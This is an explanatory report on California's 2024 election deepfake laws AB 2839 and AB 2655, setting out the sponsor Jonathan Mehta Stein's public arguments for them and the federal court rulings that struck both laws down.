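# Jonathan Mehta Stein and the Court Challenges to California's Election Deepfake Laws

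## The two laws, their sponsor and the four lawsuits

In September 2024 California enacted two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, which are images, audio or video digitally made or altered so that they pass for a real record of something that did not happen. Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) covers the people who post or send such material, and Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655) covers the large online platforms that carry it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy project that Jonathan Mehta Stein co-founded, sponsored both laws and said that they respected free speech. In August 2025 federal judge John A. Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal statute on internet services. Stein and CITED have made few public replies.

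### Stein and CITED

Stein, a civil rights attorney, became executive director of California Common Cause on 1 May 2020, after ten years on its board, according to Election SOS's *Jonathan Mehta Stein*. The organisation is the state affiliate of Common Cause, a national group that Ballotpedia's *California Common Cause* describes as focused on campaign finance and government accountability. California Common Cause launched CITED in November 2023 to work on threats to elections from disinformation, AI and deepfakes. In *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Laws to Address Unregulated AI’s Threat to Democracy*, a press release from the day of the signing, Common Cause lists Stein as executive director of California Common Cause and co-founder of CITED. CITED's director at the time was Drew Liebert.

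Stein led California Common Cause for five years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jonathan Mehta Stein*. By July 2025 the organisation had a new executive director, Darius Kemp. In Capitol Weekly's *California and AI*, a podcast episode of the opening panel at a Sacramento conference on 8 July 2025, the moderator introduced Stein as executive director of CITED. The first of the two final rulings came four weeks after the conference.

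The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a bill's sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group that develops it and advocates its passage, and its author as the member who introduces it. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the member who introduces the bill.) Assemblymember Gail Pellerin was the author of AB 2839 and Assemblymember Marc Berman the author of AB 2655. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *AB 2839 Fact Sheet* lists CITED as sponsor of Pellerin's bill. A staff analysis of Berman's bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), also names CITED as sponsor, with the League of Women Voters of California among the supporters and Oakland Privacy and the trade association TechNet among the opponents. CITED thus helped design both laws, but it had no vote on them, and the duty to defend them in court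 fell to the state's lawyers.

### AB 2839: the people who post

California already had a narrower law. Section 20010 of the Elections Code forbids distributing deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of an election with actual malice and the intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. Only the candidate in the recording may sue, and the ban does not apply if the media carries a disclosure that it has been manipulated.

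AB 2839 added a broader section, 20012. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), no person, committee or other entity may knowingly distribute, with malice, an advertisement or other election communication that contains materially deceptive content of four kinds:

- false portrayals of the words or acts of a candidate for any federal, state or local office in California, if they are reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
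- false portrayals of an elections official's words or acts in connection with a California election, if they are reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result;
- false portrayals of an elected official in the same connection, if either kind of harm is reasonably likely;
- materially false portrayals of voting machines, ballots, voting sites or other election property, if they are reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result.

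"Materially deceptive content" means audio or visual media that has been intentionally created or modified by digital means and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Small edits, such as changing the brightness or removing background noise, do not count. An "election communication" can be almost any public message, paid or unpaid, about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or vote counting, so a private person's social media post qualifies.

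Malice here means that the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require ill will. Section 20010 also requires an intent to injure or deceive, but the new section does not. A satirist who makes a fake recording of a politician knows that it is fake, and so always meets this definition of malice. Whether the satirist breaks the law then depends on whether a reasonable person would take the recording for real and whether it carries a label.

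Satire or parody that would otherwise fall under the ban is exempt only if it carries a label such as "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." In visual media, the label must be easy to read and at least as large as any other text on the screen, and in a video it must appear throughout. Audio recordings must include a spoken label at the start and end, and at least every two minutes if they run longer than two minutes. Candidates who fabricate their own words or acts need a similar label. Anyone who removes a required label, or knowingly republishes the content without it, also breaks the law. Neither AB 2839 nor AB 2655 defines satire or parody.

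The ban runs for 120 days before any election in California. For content about elections officials and voting equipment, it continues until 60 days after the election.

AB 2839 allows lawsuits by candidates and committees taking part in the election, elections officials, and any "recipient" of the content, which includes everyone who sees or hears it. Plaintiffs may ask a court to stop the distribution and may claim damages. They must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and courts must give these suits priority. A plaintiff who wins also recovers attorney's fees. The law carries no criminal penalty. It exempts news organisations and broadcasters that make clear the content is not authentic, and it imposes no liability on online services as federal law defines them.

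The legislature passed AB 2839 as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote and takes effect immediately. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the general election of 5 November and already within the 120-day period.

### AB 2655: the platforms

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024), also called the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to any public website or app that had at least a million California users in the preceding twelve months, including social networks, video-sharing sites, advertising networks and search engines. Its definition of materially deceptive content is close to the one in AB 2839, but also mentions chatbot output.

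Each platform must give California residents an easy way to report content and must respond to the person who made the report within 36 hours. It must remove qualifying content within 72 hours of the report, then find and remove identical or substantially similar copies. Removal applies to harmful false portrayals of candidates, and to false portrayals of elections officials and elected officials that are likely to undermine confidence in a result. "Candidate" has a narrower meaning than in AB 2839. It covers people running for president, vice president, state superintendent of schools and the "voter-nominated" offices (seats in Congress and the legislature and most statewide posts), but not people running for mayor.

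Other materially deceptive election content may stay up with a label stating that it "has been manipulated and is not authentic". Content that would qualify for removal gets the same label if it appears outside the removal period, which covers the 120 days before an election and, for content about elections officials, the 60 days after it. The labelling period starts six months before the election and extends to 60 days after it for content about officials, voting equipment or the count.

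A platform must remove or label content only if it knows that the content meets the statutory description or recklessly disregards that fact. The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June 2024 was stricter in requiring platforms to block deceptive posts in advance, but that requirement applied only if the content's creator had known it was false or been reckless about it. The enacted version applies regardless of the creator's state of mind.

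AB 2655 exempts satire and parody without requiring a label. This makes it more lenient toward satirists than AB 2839, although the platform must decide within 72 hours of a complaint what counts as parody. Ordinary residents can report content but cannot sue. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials can sue if a platform does not answer their report or if they disagree with its response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can also sue. Courts cannot award damages under AB 2655 and can only order the platform to remove the content, label it or fix its reporting process.

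Newsom signed a third election bill in the same package, AB 2355, which the lawsuits did not challenge. It requires political committees to put a notice on advertisements they generate or substantially alter with AI, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *In a Single Day, California Enacts Five Bills Tackling Digital Replicas* (2024). The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the law, which bans nothing and does not apply to satire or parody.

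### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political satire online as "Mr Reagan", posted a video mocking Vice President Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. In it, an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video parody. Elon Musk, the owner of X, reposted it, and Newsom denounced it on X and endorsed legislation against such material. Musk replied that "parody is legal in America", citing an invented professor with a smutty name.

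Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they filed suit minutes after Newsom signed the bills on 17 September and attached Newsom's post to the complaint as the first exhibit. They allege that the legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, replaced an unconditional parody exemption in AB 2839 with the labelling rule. They say a notice of the required size would not fit on Kohls's videos.

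### The lawsuits

Kohls sued Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber in the federal court for the Eastern District of California, where the case went to Mendez. Three more suits followed, one from the satirical website The Babylon Bee and California attorney Kelly Chang Rickert, one from X Corp., which runs X, and one from the video platform Rumble. Mendez merged the four cases.

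The main claim was that the laws violated the right to free speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech by its content, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. One less restrictive means than a ban is counterspeech, which is answering a false statement with fact-checks and rebuttals. The drafters plainly had this test in mind, since the findings at the head of both laws call fair elections a "compelling interest" and the provisions "narrowly tailored". A plaintiff can argue that a law fails the test in their own case, or can bring a facial challenge, which is a claim that the law is invalid in general.

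X Corp. and Rumble also argued that California law conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict.

The timeline below includes two kinds of ruling. A preliminary injunction blocks enforcement of a law while the case continues. Summary judgment is a final decision without a trial, which a court can issue when the important facts are not in dispute. Most of the dates come from the docket reproduced in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025), written for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* is the source for the order of 20 August 2025.

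| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Kohls sues over both laws | Case goes to Judge Mendez |
| 30 September 2024 | The Babylon Bee and Rickert sue | Mendez joins their case to Kohls's on 24 October |
| 2 October 2024 | Ruling on Kohls's motion | Preliminary injunction against AB 2839, except its rule for audio-only disclosures |
| 14 November 2024 | X Corp. sues | Next day, Mendez approves an agreement to suspend enforcement of AB 2655 |
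| 27 November 2024 | Rumble sues | Mendez joins its case to Kohls's on 19 December |
| 26 December 2024 | Consolidation order | X Corp.'s case joins the others |
| 5 August 2025 | Hearing on summary judgment | Mendez rules against AB 2655 from the bench and reserves decision on AB 2839 |
| 20 August 2025 | Final judgment on AB 2655 | Permanent injunction for X Corp. and Rumble |
| 29 August 2025 | Written order on AB 2839 | Summary judgment for the plaintiffs |
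| 19 September 2025 | State appeals | Case goes to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California |

AB 2839 was in full force for fifteen days. The state did not appeal the preliminary injunction. In January and June 2025, Mendez signed further agreed orders that kept all of AB 2655 on hold until after the August hearing.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, filed a friend-of-the-court brief for the plaintiffs, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Campaign Legal Center filed briefs for the state. The docket lists no filing by CITED or California Common Cause up to the hearing of 5 August 2025.

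## What Stein and CITED said in public

Stein and CITED argued for the two laws in interviews, press releases and a newspaper article. Nearly all of Stein's known statements date from before Kohls sued on 17 September 2024, so they show how the sponsor expected the laws to survive a First Amendment challenge. CITED published its most detailed legal defence after the laws were signed, without naming an author.

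### Before the bills passed

In January 2024 Stein discussed AI and elections on KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, in *How AI Could Threaten Our Elections*. CITED had just published a white paper, *Democracy On Edge in the Digital Age* (2024) by Leora Gershenzon and Drew Liebert, and would present its bills two months later. Stein described a deepfake of President Biden falling down the stairs of Air Force One as almost "playful". Stein thought a robocall sending voters to the wrong polling place would be much worse, as would a fake video of an elections official admitting that voting machines could be hacked.

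Interviewer Scott Shafer asked how a state could regulate without stifling innovation. Stein named two legal limits, the First Amendment and Section 230, and explained that under Section 230 even state law cannot hold platforms accountable for disinformation their users post. A state could encourage platforms to moderate such posts but not compel them, which "takes a whole set of tools off the table". Eight months later Newsom signed AB 2655, which let officials and candidates sue a platform for leaving a deepfake up. Stein was simplifying for a radio audience, and may have thought that a law without damages would avoid the problem. But in the later statements covered here, no one explains how AB 2655 was supposed to avoid that limit.

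Stein also praised a milder remedy, in which AI companies would embed hidden data in the media their tools create and platforms would use that data to label fakes. CITED put that idea into a separate bill, AB 3211, which was not among the bills Newsom signed.

Stein's comments in California Common Cause's spring and summer press releases were short and general. When the bills cleared their first committees, Stein called them the "most nuanced and most aggressive attempt in the United States" to protect democracy from digital threats (*Bills to Address AI’s Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles*). After the Assembly vote in late May, Stein said that they tackled the danger "while still respecting the First Amendment and innovation" (*Three Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Pass Assembly Floor*). When the bills left the Senate Appropriations Committee, Stein warned of a possible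 "existential threat to our democracy" (*Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Score Major Legislative Win*).

The same releases presented AB 2839 to the public as a much narrower ban than the one that took effect. In the spring, California Common Cause described it as a ban on deepfakes in political mailers, robocalls and TV ads. The May release refers to "offline election-related deepfakes", and the summer release mentions campaign ads and independent expenditures. The law Newsom signed also covers private people's social media posts, which is how it applied to Kohls. Either the legislature broadened the bill or the releases simplified it.

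### The legal argument of June 2024

Stein gave a fuller legal argument in June 2024 on *Speech Matters*, a podcast of the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement. Stein first criticized California's 2019 deepfake law, which allows action only against the person behind a fake. A case might take weeks or months, Stein said, and by then millions of people would have seen the post and others would have copied and reworked it. Chasing individual posts "just doesn't scale", so Stein wanted platforms to stop or label deceptive deepfakes before they spread. The rules would have to describe the banned content precisely enough for software to find it, or platforms would take down far more than they should.

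AB 2655 as enacted only partly follows this plan. A platform has up to 72 hours after a complaint to remove a deepfake, so one posted on the eve of an election could stay up through election day without the platform breaking the law. Software also cannot easily tell whether a video is parody or whether a reasonable person would believe it is real.

The host, Michelle Deutchman, asked whether Stein, a former lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), thought a law could be narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment and still be enforceable. "Absolutely," Stein replied, and began with labels, saying there were "no First Amendment concerns with simply labeling fake content as fake". The example was AB 3211, under which the platform adds the label. AB 2839 instead makes satirists put a notice on their own work.

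Stein also thought bans were possible if they met several conditions. A ban must not depend on the speaker's point of view. It must cover only deepfakes of candidates, elections officials or elected officials that are reasonably likely both to deceive voters and to either affect the outcome or keep people from voting, so falsity alone is not enough. It must also be limited to a period around the election. Stein said the state's compelling interest was protecting democracy and elections. Stein also said that CITED talked regularly with the ACLU and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and that both were helping to shape the bills, in some cases by opposing them. Stein admitted that the bills were entering "some new territory".

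This is a recognisable attempt to meet strict scrutiny, but it has two weaknesses. First, a law that treats all viewpoints alike can still restrict speech by its content, which triggers strict scrutiny. Second, AB 2839 as enacted is broader than Stein described. It requires only that a deepfake of a candidate be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, not that it affect the election's outcome.

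Stein did not expect the bills to take effect until 2025, and advised listeners in the meantime to go directly to news organisations they trusted and check any clip that seemed too good to be true, because reporters would be debunking the fakes. Such debunking is counterspeech, which a court would weigh as an alternative to a ban. Stein evidently thought it insufficient in the long run, and warned that people who could not tell what was real might stop voting or believe only what suited them. But Stein did not argue that fact-checks fail against deepfakes in particular.

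### The Sacramento Bee article

The legislature passed AB 2655 at the end of August. In a statement issued by the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024) on 28 August, Stein said that social media companies "profit so mightily" from hosting the nation's democratic discourse that they had a responsibility to take "modest steps" to protect it. Six days later, two weeks before the signing and the first lawsuit, The Sacramento Bee published an article by Berman and Stein, *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election*, which deals only with AB 2655. The article is written in Berman's first person ("I, Asm. Marc Berman"), so it is safer to treat it as an argument that Stein endorsed than as Stein's own wording.

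Berman and Stein began their argument with the harm, listing a fake video of Ukraine's president ordering his troops to surrender, fake audio of a Taiwanese presidential candidate endorsing opponents, and a sexually explicit fake of Cara Hunter, a candidate for the Northern Ireland Assembly. They then imagined a recording of a county registrar admitting that voting machines had been hacked. They wrote that anyone could now make such fakes for a few dollars and aim them at immigrants, communities of color, and young or old voters. They added that one deepfake released on the eve of the election might decide a close presidential race, and that one or two votes could decide a local race.

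These cases show that political deepfakes exist and can be cruel, but they are weaker evidence that deepfakes affect elections. Hunter won her race, and Berman and Stein gave no example of a deepfake changing a result.

They also argued that companies that host and profit from political debate should accept "very minimal, basic responsibilities" to maintain it. They considered the extra work reasonable because platforms already had to review posts for child sexual abuse material. That comparison addresses the work of screening but not the difficulty of the judgement. Child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever posts it, but to apply AB 2655, a platform must decide whether a recording is fake, whether it would fool a reasonable person, whether it is likely to do a particular kind of harm and whether it is satire.

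Berman and Stein made their constitutional argument in one sentence. They wrote that because the bill was "narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest", protecting elections from disinformation designed to defraud voters, "it does not violate the First Amendment". Elsewhere in the article, they supported the claim of narrow tailoring by noting that the bill covered only a short period around an election, applied to limited classes of content and required that platforms know the content to be deceptive. They did not discuss whether labels or fact-checks alone would be enough, which is the central question under strict scrutiny, and they did not mention Section 230. They also told readers that platforms would have to "block the posting" of such content, which fits the June draft better than the complaint-based system the legislature had just passed.

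Berman and Stein also cited a November 2023 poll by Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies. It found that 84% of California voters were concerned about digital threats to elections and that 73% thought state government had a "responsibility" to act. Stein had cited the poll on KQED too, where he said that more than three quarters of every group, including supporters of each party, were concerned.

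The figures are good evidence that legislators were responding to a widespread worry, and they may lend some support to the claim that the state's interest was serious. They have little bearing on whether the laws were constitutional. The pollsters questioned voters months before CITED presented its bills, and the reported answers are about the problem and the state's role, not a ban on particular speech. Even overwhelming support for the bills would not show that they were the least restrictive way to serve the state's interest, and the First Amendment exists partly to protect speech that a majority would like to suppress.

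### The signing and the First Amendment Notes

Stein made two statements on 17 September, the day of the signing and of Kohls's suit. In the Common Cause press release, Stein praised California for acting with "nuance and ambition" where Congress had refused to act. In a release from Assemblymember Marc Berman's office, *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, Stein blamed a "hands-off, laissez faire approach to social media regulation" for serious social problems and said that California would not repeat the mistake with AI. Stein celebrated the signing in both statements, and neither release mentions a lawsuit. Liebert, also quoted in the Common Cause release, called the bills "nuanced, balanced, and forward-looking".

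CITED's most detailed defence of the laws is *CITED: First Amendment Notes*, an undated page on Common Cause's website. The page names no author, so its words cannot be attributed to Stein. Its opening sentence refers to bills that Newsom "recently signed", which puts it after 17 September. Its post number falls between those of the signing release and a post of 16 December 2024. CITED described AB 2839 as in effect and did not mention the injunction of 2 October, so it most likely wrote the page in the second half of September, though it may have written it later and left the injunction out.

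The Notes came after Kohls's suit, which he filed within minutes of the signing. They are best read as an answer to the general objection that Kohls also raised, rather than a reply to his suit. CITED did not mention Kohls, the Harris video or any court case, and free-speech lawyers had been urging Newsom to veto AB 2839 on the same grounds before anyone sued.

CITED made five main claims about AB 2839:

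- The law covers only content that would deceive a reasonable person, a test that courts apply in many fields. Material that is "obviously fake, jokey, cartoonish, or satirical" is untouched.
- It requires malice on the part of the distributor.
- Parody realistic enough to fool a reasonable person is lawful if it tells viewers that someone has digitally created or manipulated it.
- The ban applies only close to an election, when the risk of disinformation is highest.
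- "Only Bad Actors Have Anything to Worry About", because the law does not affect anyone who is not trying to deceive fellow Americans and fraudulently undermine an election.

The first four are broadly accurate summaries, with some omissions. CITED did not mention the rule on the label's size, which was one of Kohls's main complaints. The time limit is also less narrow than it sounds, because in a year like 2024, with a statewide primary in March and a general election in November, the two 120-day periods cover about eight months, not counting local or special elections.

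The fifth claim is wrong, because malice under AB 2839 does not require an intent to deceive. A satirist who posts a convincing and damaging fake of a candidate as a joke, without the label, can be sued. CITED concedes this in its third point, since realistic parody would not need a label if the law affected only people who set out to defraud voters.

The Notes are less reliable on AB 2655. CITED wrote that the law applies to content distributed "with malice", but in the enacted version the platform's knowledge matters, not the poster's. One of CITED's examples is a TikTok deepfake of a local mayor taking a bribe just before election day. The law probably would not require TikTok to remove that video, because the law's definition of a candidate excludes candidates for mayor and a faked bribe does not in itself cast doubt on an election result. At most, TikTok would probably have to label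 it.

### Responses to the lawsuits and rulings

California Common Cause responded to the X Corp. suit. Common Cause's website lists a press release on it, *Elon Musk, X Sue to Halt CA’s New Flagship Anti-Disinformation Law*. An unsigned post, California Common Cause's *X is suing to stop our anti-disinfo law* (2024), followed on 16 December. In the post, the group describes the case as "people power vs. billionaires who want to profit off of lies", thanks Bonta's team for defending AB 2655 and promises to work on strengthening the safeguards in 2025. The post does not address X Corp.'s legal arguments or mention Section 230, the injunction against AB 2839 or the state's agreement a month earlier to suspend enforcement of AB 2655.

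No comment by Stein on the October 2024 injunction or the August 2025 rulings has been found in press coverage or on Common Cause's pages. Stein may have commented on a podcast or on social media, where a remark is easy to miss.

Stein's job had also changed between the two sets of rulings. Common Cause was advertising for a new California executive director by 3 March 2025 (*Executive Director, CA*, 2025), and Kemp held the post by July. Stein had been CITED's board chair in 2024, when Liebert was its director. The moderator of the July 2025 conference panel introduced Stein as CITED's executive director, but no CITED or Common Cause page confirms that title, and it is unclear what position Stein has held in 2026. The lack of a known comment is no evidence that Stein accepted the rulings or lost faith in the laws, since CITED was not a party to the cases and reporters had more obvious people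 to call. Associated Press' *California's new law against election deepfakes blocked by judge* (2024), for example, quoted Newsom's spokesperson, Kohls's lawyer and a lawyer from the First Amendment Coalition.

Izzy Gardon, a spokesperson for the governor's office, told the Associated Press in October 2024 that the courts would uphold the state's power to regulate deepfakes. After the August 2025 hearing, a spokeswoman for the office defended "common sense labeling requirements" in The Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*.

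Public Citizen, a consumer group that also supported AB 2839, addressed the substance of the injunction in *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes*. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that counterspeech does not work against a deepfake because the candidate has to ask people to disbelieve their own eyes and ears, and that a disclosure rule was therefore the least restrictive solution. He acknowledged that the label for satire and the font-size rule appeared to have influenced the judge. The Bee article and the First Amendment Notes contain no comparable argument about counterspeech.

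## The court rulings against AB 2839

Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2839 twice, first on Kohls's request for a preliminary injunction and then on summary judgment. Both times he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections but held that the law restricted more speech than that interest required. In the second ruling he also found that the law favoured some viewpoints and speakers over others, that its terms were too vague, and that no part of it could be saved.

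### The preliminary injunction of October 2024

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that he is likely to win the case, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In free-speech cases, the first point usually settles the others, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, follows that pattern.

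The state's lawyers first argued that AB 2839 did not restrict protected speech. They relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The justices refused to place false speech as a whole outside the First Amendment, but they left room for laws against lies that cause a legally recognised harm or bring the liar a material gain. The Attorney General of California's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) compares fakes that hurt a candidate to defamation, and fakes that undermine trust in an election result to fraud.

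Mendez rejected both comparisons. AB 2839 covered content "reasonably likely" to cause harm, even if no harm occurred, and it protected a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. He read the exceptions in *Alvarez* as limited to established legal wrongs, which did not include harm to "electoral integrity". He also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. *Sullivan* gives less support for protecting a fake of a named candidate, because it allows public officials to sue over defamatory lies told knowingly or recklessly.

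Mendez applied strict scrutiny because he found that AB 2839 covered protected speech and regulated it by content. The law applied only to speech about elections, and whether that speech was lawful depended on whether it was true. He gave "substantial weight" to the state's interest in fair elections, but the law also had to be the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Mendez named three less restrictive alternatives: counterspeech; existing claims such as defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement; and a labelling rule, which he said might be constitutional if it were narrow enough.

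The law probably doesn't cover AI-generated estimates of voter turnout by themselves, though he gave them as an example of its breadth. He suggested they might be unlawful because they could undermine confidence in a result, but the law covers false portrayals of candidates, officials and election property.

The only provision Mendez left in force required spoken disclosures in audio-only media at the start, at the end and, in longer recordings, at least every two minutes. Neither side had raised this provision, and he thought it reasonable on its face. Its practical effect is unclear because it set the terms for an exemption from a ban he had just blocked.

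The state had asked Mendez to block only the provisions that affected Kohls and leave those on elections officials and voting equipment in place. Mendez declined because those provisions also restricted speech based on its content. The injunction stopped Bonta and Weber from enforcing the rest of the law against anyone. Three weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order re Kohls Preliminary Injunction* (2024) confirmed that the injunction covered The Babylon Bee and Rickert.

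### Discrimination, lawsuits and vagueness

By March 2025 the state had changed its approach. Its lawyers conceded in the Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) that AB 2839 regulated content and had to survive strict scrutiny, but they argued that it was one of the rare laws that could.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint and speaker as well as content. It banned fakes that made a candidate look bad or weakened confidence in an election, but allowed fakes that did the opposite. Stein had said in June 2024 that a ban must not depend on the speaker's point of view, a condition the law failed on Mendez's reading. The law also treated speakers differently. Candidates could post fakes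 of themselves with a label, and broadcasters could air fakes with a disclaimer, but a private person could use the labelling exemption only for satire or parody.

The viewpoint finding mattered because of the standard for a facial challenge. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the challengers had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The state listed many applications it thought valid, including defamatory fakes, fraud on voters and foreign interference. Mendez cited *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid even if it has valid applications. He added that the invalid applications would regularly outweigh the valid ones anyway.

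One objection is that defamation law also punishes only falsehoods that hurt someone. The challengers' lawyers, Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, answered it in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) by citing *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), which allows a state to ban libel in general but not to single out libel critical of the government.

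Mendez thought AB 2839 differed most from defamation law in who could sue. Only the person harmed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let anyone who saw or heard a fake sue, even over a repost. He feared that malicious suits would discourage lawful speech. He did not discuss the two safeguards the state had pointed to, which were the ordinary rules on who has standing to sue and the requirement of clear and convincing evidence.

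Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague, a question he had left open in October. He gave the example of an AI-generated video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's base but repel other voters, so no one could reliably say whether it was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered Kohls's Harris video, and Mendez took this as a sign that ordinary speakers could not tell what the law prohibited. The state had argued that uncertainty at the margins does not invalidate a law, but Kohls's video started the case and is hard to call marginal.

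### The evidence on counterspeech

In September 2024 the state had six days to respond to Kohls's suit, and it relied mainly on news reports, legislative analyses and a few studies. One study found that unsupported claims of voter fraud reduced confidence in elections and that fact-checks did not measurably restore it. The study dealt with fraud claims in general, so it was only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

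For summary judgment, the state added a declaration by the political scientist R. Michael Alvarez. According to the California Attorney General's summary, Alvarez described tools that make realistic fakes in seconds and a database of more than 800 political deepfakes. He cited research indicating that such fakes can affect whether people vote, how they see candidates and whether they trust election results.

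Alvarez also explained why counterspeech might fail. Deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they keep influencing viewers who know they are fake. They can spread faster than corrections, and they circulate in encrypted messages and private groups where officials cannot see them.

Mendez accepted Alvarez's evidence of the danger and cited it in finding that the state had a compelling interest. On the remedy, he sided with the plaintiffs' expert, Ayers, who described the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, as "scalable solutions" already in use. Mendez concluded that California had provided "no substantial evidence" that milder measures would be ineffective.

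This part of the ruling is open to criticism. Ayers's evidence, as Mendez reported it, counters the claim that corrections cannot keep up, but not the claim that a fake leaves an impression even after a correction. Judges are also not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence on summary judgment, as the state had reminded Mendez.

But the state had the burden of proof, and its lawyers weakened their position by arguing that labelling could not undo the harm of seeing a deepfake while also defending an exemption that relied on labels. They could reply that a label on the video itself reaches viewers before the deepfake makes an impression.

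Alvarez's evidence on corrections also had little bearing on the narrower laws that Mendez suggested. He wrote that California could restrict its ban to falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm. He also mentioned public education and committees to combat deceptive election content.

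### The sponsor's four claims in court

The sponsor defended the law mainly as narrowly tailored, and the state's lawyers cited its eight conditions for liability, including knowledge, malice, digital manipulation, a likely harm and closeness to an election. The challengers replied that the law still covered text messages to friends and posts by people with few followers. They also argued that it missed fakes that might sway voters, such as the "Swifties for Trump" images of supposed Taylor Swift fans, which did not depict a candidate or official. Mendez agreed that the law covered too much, including deepfakes that the Constitution protects.

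The malice requirement in AB 2839 did not make the law constitutional. The state argued that the requirement matched the standard for defamation of public figures and protected anyone who shared a fake by accident. The challengers answered that knowing falsehoods are still protected unless they fall within a historical exception such as defamation or fraud. Mendez held that under *Alvarez*, even an intent to deceive and manipulate voters was not enough to remove protection. Defamation law requires malice in addition to injury to reputation, but AB 2839 combined malice with a much looser idea of harm.

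CITED had also said that the reasonable-person test did not cover obvious jokes. The state's lawyers agreed, citing a *Saturday Night Live* sketch and a video of Newsom taking the first step on the moon as examples. The challengers said that the law covered content that merely "falsely appeared" authentic in some respect, and that much parody is deliberately made to look authentic. They noted that Donald Trump had once shared a Babylon Bee article as real news, and that *USA Today* consulted fifteen sources before concluding that another was satire.

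Mendez found that the law covered the plaintiffs' work because ordinary people had mistaken it for authentic recordings. The state had cited a defamation case, *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), for a stricter test, under which the law would apply only if a reasonable reader could be misled, not just because some readers were. Mendez did not address that distinction. If the state's reading is right, AB 2839 covered much less parody than he thought.

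The fourth claim was that realistic parody remained lawful if it carried a label. The state compared the label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review under "exacting scrutiny", a test that does not require the least restrictive means. It called the label a factual statement and a minimal burden. The challengers replied that it would ruin deadpan jokes, such as the Bee's fake Newsom advertisement, in which "Newsom" insists that the message is "100% real". Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law forced satirists to add words to creative work. A mandatory disclaimer, he wrote, "would kill the joke". In his October ruling, however, he had said that a sufficiently narrow labelling rule might survive.

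### Kohls's video and the Biden robocall

The main example for both the state and CITED was a robocall that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. An AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had paid for the calls, which appeared to come from a former state party chair's number. AB 2839 did not apply in New Hampshire, but the table compares how the law would treat Kohls's video with how it would treat a similar call to Californians.

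| Element of AB 2839 | Kohls's Harris video | Biden robocall, if made in California |
|---|---|---|
| Digital creation or alteration | Yes, an AI voice combined with real clips | Yes, an AI voice |
| Election communication | Yes, a public post about a candidate | Yes, a mass call about voting |
| Authentic to a reasonable person | Disputed | Almost certainly |
| Malice | Yes, Kohls knew the voice was fake | Yes, if the consultant knew the voice was fake |
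| Likely harm | Probably, to Harris's reputation or prospects | Arguably, to Biden's prospects if supporters stayed home |
| Timing | Covered if posted between 17 September and the 2024 election | Covered, shortly before a primary |
| Exemption | Available with the full parody label | None |

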